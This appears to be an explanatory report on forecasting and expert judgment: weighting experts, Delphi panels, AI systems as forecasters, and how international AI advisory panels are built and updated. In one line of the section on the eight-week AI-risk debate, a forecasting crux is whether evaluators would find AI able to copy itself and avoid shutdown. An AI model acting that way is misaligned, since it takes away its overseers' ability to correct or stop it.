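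| Expert | Answers outside the range | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 0% |

With a cutoff of 0.05, Expert C gets no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would miss five or more answers only about twice in a thousand tests. Even without a cutoff, C's weight would be under 1%, although C has the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting. In real studies, information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

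Suppose the target question is whether a new virus will kill more than 10,000 people. A's answer implies a 30% chance, B's 10% and C's 1%. Averaging these with equal weights gives 14%, and using Cooke's weights gives 26%.

Luck can greatly affect the weights. If two experts are equally good and perfectly calibrated, there is about a one in seven chance that one will miss none of the ten answers and the other will miss two. Their simplified accuracy scores would then be 1 and 0.26, so one expert would get nearly four times the other's weight.

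*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tests whether the weights help in practice. It covers 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The weights beat a plain average in 32 studies when scored on the questions used to set them, but that is a weak test because the weights were already fitted to those answers. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored them on the rest. The weights beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if they made no difference.

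The weighted forecasts won under a scoring rule that multiplied accuracy by information, as the method itself does. On the held-back questions, they had about 75% of the plain average's accuracy score but about twice its information score, because their ranges were much narrower and somewhat less well calibrated. An engineer choosing between designs might accept that, but a body that plans for disasters may prefer the plain average, since it has more to lose from an outcome outside the range than from a range that is too wide.

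Other researchers got less favourable results from the studies before 2006. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, held back one question at a time and found that the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this to 40 studies and found that the weights did worse on held-back questions than on the questions used to set them. But Eggstaff and colleagues made 75 million test predictions and found the weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of them. These predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so their number adds little certainty. None of these tests covers the target questions, because the true answers rarely become known.

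The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular way of weighting their judgments. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. The best expert's accuracy score was typically hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst one's.

The 2017 paper also warns about the common method of averaging the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert is sure that deaths will be between 0 and 10 and another is sure they will be between 90 and 100, this method gives a range of 45 to 55, which neither believes. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges possible. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the ends gave ranges that failed a standard test of accuracy.

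Volcanologists used Cooke's method during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where it was "a key decision-support procedure" between 1995 and 2018, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Experts who monitor one eruption for two decades get repeated practice on the same system, which experts facing a new virus lack. The experts who are slowest to see that the new outbreak is different may also score best on calibration questions about past ones. Colson and Cooke also accept that there may be no predictive expertise to weight when an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour, as deaths in a pandemic do.

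Organisers can also choose forecasters by their records on real events. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that prediction markets and forecasting polls were equally good at identifying consistently accurate people. Building these records requires many questions to have closed, so a government would have to start asking them before the crisis.

### Delphi panels and sincere dissent

Cooke's method combines experts' separate answers mathematically, while the Delphi method has experts respond to one another. In each Delphi round, they give estimates and reasons, usually anonymously, then see everyone else's and may revise their own. Anonymity should reduce reputational herding, because experts who disagree with the group don't risk being publicly wrong alone.

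Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups usually made better estimates than ordinary discussion groups or a plain average of first answers. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence of how well Delphi works for specialists facing something new.

The main danger is that people move towards the group's view just because it is the group's view. If each adviser in the mixed panel above moved halfway towards the average, the estimates would become 81, 91, 101, 116 and 121. The average would still be 102, but the spread would halve. The panel would look twice as sure, even though no one had learned anything about the outbreak. A Delphi report should therefore include the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

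Some organisations try to protect disagreement by asking a member to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in a 2001 experiment. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than people who faced someone assigned to disagree. The experiment did not measure forecast accuracy, so it gives only indirect support for putting dissenters on a forecasting panel.

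A plausible reason for the difference is that an assigned critic would object whether or not the plan was sound, so the objection itself is no evidence against the plan, although the critic's arguments may still be good. A sincere dissenter has looked at the evidence and come to a different view, often at some personal risk.

The result applies to some red teams, which are groups that an organisation asks to attack its own plans or systems. If a red team breaks into a computer network, the break-in proves the weakness, whether or not the team believed in it beforehand. But a red team that disputes a forecast can't prove its point until the outcome is known, and colleagues can dismiss its objections as part of its job. To challenge a forecast, an organisation should look for people who already disagree with it, as the American nuclear regulator did for its review of the Reactor Safety Study.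 In March 2020, Steven Riley would have been a better critic of SAGE's plan than a colleague told to find fault with it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If sincere disagreement is valuable, a long and serious debate should bring people who disagree closer to the truth, or at least to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a debate, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder and the effective altruism community.

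For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small movement was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

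Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. In one illustration, a participant who puts catastrophe at 25% gives some event a 20% chance of happening. The participant's forecast of catastrophe falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. One of the best cruxes they found was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

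Despite their different headline forecasts, both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

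Much of the remaining disagreement was about which starting point to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. The two starting points are competing reference classes, like the two that gave different forecasts for the Millennium problems, and no event before 2030 was likely to settle which one fits.

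Debate should work better where feedback comes sooner, as it did for the teams in the geopolitical tournament. The AI project was also small, deliberately recruited people whose views were far apart, and had no comparison group that spent eight weeks reading without arguing. It is therefore weak evidence against debate in general, but it gives governments good reason not to expect a few months of discussion to produce agreement on long-range AI risk.

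Averaging doesn't solve the government's problem either, because the result depends on the method. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2% would be justified by the first figure but not the second. It may be better to look for measures that both sides would support given their own estimates. There may be quite a few, since one sceptic called even a 1% risk high.

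### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now supply a forecast in minutes that would take a team of people days. In Metaculus's summer 2026 test, where ten professional forecasters narrowly beat the ten best bots, the margin was 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports. On a yes-or-no question, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

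A score of −0.26 means that the bots typically gave the outcome a probability only 0.3% lower than the professionals did, for example 59.8% instead of 60%. The spring 2025 score of −20 means a probability about 18% lower. These comparisons are imprecise. In spring 2026, Metaculus measured a professional lead of 1.25 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly 5 points to a deficit of more than 2.

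In the summer test, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

All 274 bots pooled together scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Weak bots presumably lowered the pooled score, and the good ones may have made many of the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, although three different companies built them. If three equally accurate forecasters had independent errors, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging cuts it by only 8%. The three models are clearly not independent advisers, although the correlation overstates how similarly they think, since a real surprise makes all forecasters wrong at once.

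Combining human and machine forecasts may be more useful. In an early experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* found that showing the models the human median improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better. If this holds for current models, an advisory body should collect both sets of forecasts before sharing either with the other group.

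In July 2026, ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, gave a result similar to Metaculus's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating how the same people would do on newer questions.

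Critics object that the systems can see market prices on some of the questions. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that sports databases or climate records can answer some of the supposedly harder questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about prices matters for crisis advice because there may be no market to copy in the first days of a new outbreak. The Metaculus test is less open to this objection because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

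A government also needs to know what will happen if it acts, and AI systems have a weaker record on such conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

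Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a lockdown halves deaths in every epidemic wave, from 20,000 to 10,000 in a severe wave and from 2,000 to 1,000 in a mild one. Severe and mild waves are equally common, and the government locks down in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. An accurate forecaster will then expect 9,100 deaths if there is a lockdown and 3,800 if there isn't. A minister might conclude that lockdowns increase deaths, but expected deaths are higher with a lockdown only because the government usually locks down in severe waves.

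The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same wave with and without a lockdown. Only one of those outcomes ever happens, so researchers can't score these forecasts directly. Alexander reports that the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. Skill at forecasting in the game may not carry over to governments and epidemics, but researchers would at least learn whether a system can tell a cause from a warning sign.

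AI systems have had the same difficulty as human forecasters in predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, shortly before OpenAI's proof, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Adding the AI forecasts to a human panel's would have made the average look better supported without making it more accurate.

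## How AI advisory bodies are built, and what the record implies for them

At least three international bodies now advise governments on the science of AI. Their founders had to decide who should take part, how to handle dissent and how often to revise the advice. Experience from earlier crises is relevant to all three decisions.

### Three bodies and their rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from universities, companies and civil society, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's FAQ page. The panel must publish a summary report every year, without recommending policies, and can add briefs on single topics.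 It is not allowed to cover military uses of AI.

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). That opposition matters because American companies build many of the leading models, and the panel cannot compel those companies to answer questions. The members released a preliminary report in July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

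The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and had full control over the text. They make no policy recommendations. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did reviewers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some nominees are government officials. Britain's was the chief scientific adviser in its technology department, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*.

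The EU's scientific panel has the narrower job of helping regulators enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). A majority of its 60 experts can send the Commission's AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or ask for changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the panel in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, almost two years after the EU adopted the Act.

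| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40 experts, some from companies | A chair, over 30 writers, and advisers whom governments nominate | 60 experts, none working for an AI provider |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose interests, but the July report does not list them | Principles from 2024 ask for openness about contributors' interests | Public declarations, and no jobs or contracts with providers that could affect independence |
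| Speed of revision | Yearly, plus briefs | Yearly, with two short updates in late 2025 | Alerts at any time, which the AI Office must process within two weeks |
| Disagreement | "Broad consensus", with no member bound to every point | The chair decides, and nominees can have dissent noted | Votes |
| Probabilities | None in the summary of the first report | Some, from outside forecasters | Rules don't ask for them |
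| Access to unreleased models | No right to it | No right to it | No direct right, but members can ask the Commission to request information |
| Scoring of past judgments | No earlier report to score | A look back in words, without scores | Rules don't ask for it |

The Safety Report's dispute rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Officials wrote that document for the first edition, so practice may have changed since.

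The three bodies share contributors, so a minister who hears the same warning from all three should not count it as three independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least nine other people who wrote parts of the Safety Report, advised on it or reviewed it, including the EU panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence for some of its statements about AI.

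### What laboratories know and panels don't

All three bodies work mainly from published evidence, which lags behind what AI companies know. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

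Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and employees who worry about safety may have been the most willing to talk. But the proof is public, and neither company disputes that the gap exists in the replies Mills quotes. The gap could also widen, because people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would stop outsiders from testing the strongest ones.

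The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table shows by what factor that length would have grown since a measurement of a given age.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
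| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 22.6 |

Suppose a company holds a model for three months before releasing it, outsiders take three months to measure it, and a panel takes six months to write and review its report. The evidence is a year old when the report is published, and by then AI may be able to do tasks three to eight times as long as those in the report.

The UN panel points out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Before the panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) had pointed out a related problem, that a scientific body that accepts only peer-reviewed research excludes the companies' most current information.

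Only the EU panel has a formal way to ask for more information, and it is slow. The member in charge of a task needs the support of 20 people, a third of the panel. Once the AI Office considers the request complete, it has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office agrees, the Commission may write to the company. Only the member in charge and the contributors to that task (normally two) can see the reply. If they find something alarming, the other 57 members would presumably have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence. It is also doubtful whether a request could cover a model that a company never sells, because the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that put models on the European market.

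A simpler measure would be for a panel to ask every leading company the same few questions each quarter, such as how long a software task its best internal model can complete. Companies could refuse or choose flattering tests, but the panel could publish which ones refused. The head of Google DeepMind came much closer on the first Millennium problem than most outside experts did, which is direct evidence that inside information helps. The IMF's failure before 2008 suggests, by analogy, that access is not enough, since its staff had most of the relevant facts about banks and did not use them.

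### Generalist forecasters

Superforecasters are used to stating probabilities, checking their accuracy and changing their minds, which few scientists on AI advisory panels have had to do. The strongest objection to appointing superforecasters is that they underestimated AI progress even more than specialists did, so adding them would have made a panel's average forecast less accurate. This evidence is direct but comes from a few related trends.

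A panel can publish generalists' forecasts without giving the generalists a vote. Bengio and colleagues already do this for one question from a pilot study, which asked how likely it is that, within the next few years, AI will advance as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% for specialists in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. If the acceleration happens, the specialists' Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.64 and the superforecasters' 0.85. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.006. Readers could not have told from a combined forecast of 14% which group had judged better.

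Superforecasters may deserve more weight on whether governments will pass a particular law or whether an international agreement will hold. The argument for this is by analogy, since these questions resemble the political ones on which they earned their reputation. They could also work as a panel's staff, writing questions with clear answers and recording the results.

### Company staff

Company staff have the most current knowledge of AI and the most to gain or lose from a panel's findings. The UN panel admits them. The EU panel bars members from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, but only during their term, so former employees can join. Two of its members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees understand how the companies operate, but their knowledge of the models soon becomes outdated.

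Declaring an interest does not remove its effect on judgment. The mortgage managers who bought bigger houses in 2005 appear to have sincerely believed in the boom their salaries depended on. Current employees of AI companies also owe their employers confidentiality, so they could bring their company's bias to a panel but be unable to share the information that would make them useful.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests keeping people with industry ties off the main committee but allowing up to three in each working group. Another option is to treat company staff as witnesses. The EU panel can hold hearings, and must publish who took part and what it concluded. If company researchers gave dated forecasts at such hearings, the panel could later score the forecasts and learn whose to trust. There is direct evidence that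 insiders know more, but the case for keeping them from voting rests on analogies with mortgage finance and drug research.

The critics of the UN panel are also concerned about undisclosed interests. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict. Publishing these interests would take little effort and would let outsiders check a concern like Ukraine's about an expert nominated by Russia.

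### Probabilities and a record of errors

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD's analysts consider all four plausible. Almost any outcome would fit one of them, so nobody can score this judgment for accuracy. It also does little to help governments plan. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of acceleration is above 10%, officials need to know whether "plausible" means 3% or 30%.

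The second edition also reviews the first, concluding that developments "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress outlined there. That is probably true, but readers can't check it without knowing what rate of progress "rapid" meant.

Outsiders can check the writers' claims where they give numbers. In February 2026 the writers reported that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that the length of task it could complete had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, they wrote, AI could complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. At that rate, going from half an hour to three hours would take about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months, but AI reached three hours in April 2026, two months after publication. The writers had clearly said that their forecast depended on the trend continuing, and the half-hour figure was probably already some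 months old. Still, a government that had planned around 2027 would have needed to know quickly that the trend had sped up.

The main objection to publishing probabilities is that they would suggest more precision than anyone has. Forty experts from around the world might also bargain over each number until it meant little, and some might follow their colleagues to avoid being wrong alone. A panel can reduce these problems by collecting each member's forecast anonymously and publishing the whole spread instead of one agreed figure.

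Publishing the spread would also address a complaint about dissent. The UN panel's stated task includes documenting scientific disagreements, but Tucker and colleagues argue that its first report smooths them into a broad consensus. The Safety Report's rules allow footnotes, which can explain why one nominee disagrees, and a published spread would show how many other nominees disagree too.

Even if a panel makes only a few forecasts, they can reveal large errors, though not small differences in skill. If a well-calibrated panel gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each, five or more will happen only about 3% of the time. Ten forecasts could thus reveal errors as large as those made about AI since 2022, as long as the forecasts didn't all depend on the same trend.

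Someone outside the panel should grade its predictions. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) says he makes predictions every year and later grades them, which is more than any of the three bodies does. But the three past predictions he picks as examples all came true. No government panel on AI has tried publishing its errors, so the expected benefit of doing so rests on an analogy with forecasting tournaments, where scores showed which people were consistently accurate.

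### Updates between annual reports

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they added short updates to the Safety Report. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025).

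The UN panel's first report shows how quickly figures go out of date. In July 2026 it gave the best score on the FrontierMath test as 88%. By September the best was 94%, and AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The panel plans to issue briefs before its next full report, but its named topics, such as the environment and child safety, do not include the pace of AI progress.

Frequent updates give reviewers less time and create more chances to overreact to noise, as Massey and Wu's participants did in stable settings. They also take up members' time. The UN panel needed more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person to produce one preliminary report. SAGE met often in March 2020 but still kept an estimate of the doubling time that was too long, which suggests that frequent meetings alone do not make advisers question their assumptions.

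A panel could instead decide in advance what would trigger an update. It might promise one within a month if AI completes tasks twice as long as the panel's last published trend implied. The Safety Report's trend implied that task length would grow from half an hour in February 2026 to about 37 minutes in April, so anything above 73 minutes would have triggered an update. The actual figure was 180 minutes. There is direct evidence that annual figures go out of date, but nobody has tested whether such triggers would lead to better decisions.

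The EU panel's alerts could be faster than any written update, but 31 of its 60 members have to agree. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as checking a possible one, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. But if members vote yes only when they think the danger is more likely than not, the panel will send no alert even when every member puts the chance at 30%. The Act requires only a reason to suspect a risk, so members can properly vote for an alert that they expect to turn out false. This argument comes from pandemic precautions, and nobody yet knows how many false alerts the AI Office could receive before it stopped taking them seriously.

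### Specialists from the fields that AI affects

AI researchers often lack the knowledge to judge how AI will affect hospitals or jobs. The UN panel gives the example of an AI system that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. The system saved patients from blindness together with an existing care network that made sure they were treated. The panel also cites evidence that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour economist is much better placed than a computer scientist to explain the difference.

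The strongest objection is that specialists will rely on their field's past just when AI is changing it, and that many of them have jobs or budgets at stake. A radiologist judging how soon AI will replace radiologists has both problems. Breadth also reduces focus, and the Carnegie Endowment's experts warned that a body covering every topic the world cares about could lose coherence. The UN panel's report already has seven domains.

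Economists and policy specialists on the 2025 expert panel gave much the same forecasts of AI's pace as computer scientists, which is some direct evidence that including people from other fields does not harm such forecasts. The evidence that specialists improve advice about AI's effects is mostly by analogy. The closest cases are the IMF, where macroeconomists worked apart from colleagues who understood banks, and the dispute over airborne spread. Advisory bodies may do best to bring in specialists for particular questions. The UN panel can create working groups and consult outside experts, and the Commission can choose members of the EU panel for each task by their expertise.

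### How fast, how harmful and what to do

Forecasts of AI progress have been scored, and most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance. There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of harm. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a claim that no event could disprove. Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't settle how likely catastrophe is either, since accurate and inaccurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament were about equally worried about it.

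Panels could build a track record by forecasting nearer-term harms. For example, they could predict how many serious incidents companies will report to European regulators next year, or how employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI will change. Incident counts are an imperfect measure, because they also rise when reporting improves. But a panel that made such forecasts would at least find out whether it tends to exaggerate or miss harms.

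Policy advice is even harder to score, because scoring it requires knowing what would have happened without the policy. The UN panel calls the evidence on whether existing governance measures work "thin". The panel and the Safety Report both avoid recommendations, which helps protect them from political pressure. Someone else then has to weigh the drawbacks of each measure, and in Britain in 2020 no group had that job. Without making recommendations, a panel could still help by estimating how likely each measure is to achieve its aim and stating how weak the evidence is.

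The UN panel and the Safety Report both describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks locking in measures that don't work, while waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to act. A government could respond by deciding now which measures it will introduce if AI passes a stated threshold, such as completing week-long software projects without help. Advice about harms is untested, but officials could time their response to those harms by measuring capabilities, which outsiders can check for any model they can test. Officials would still have to choose the threshold using judgments about harm that have not been scored for accuracy, and the rule would fail if a company kept the first model to pass the threshold in-house and told nobody.
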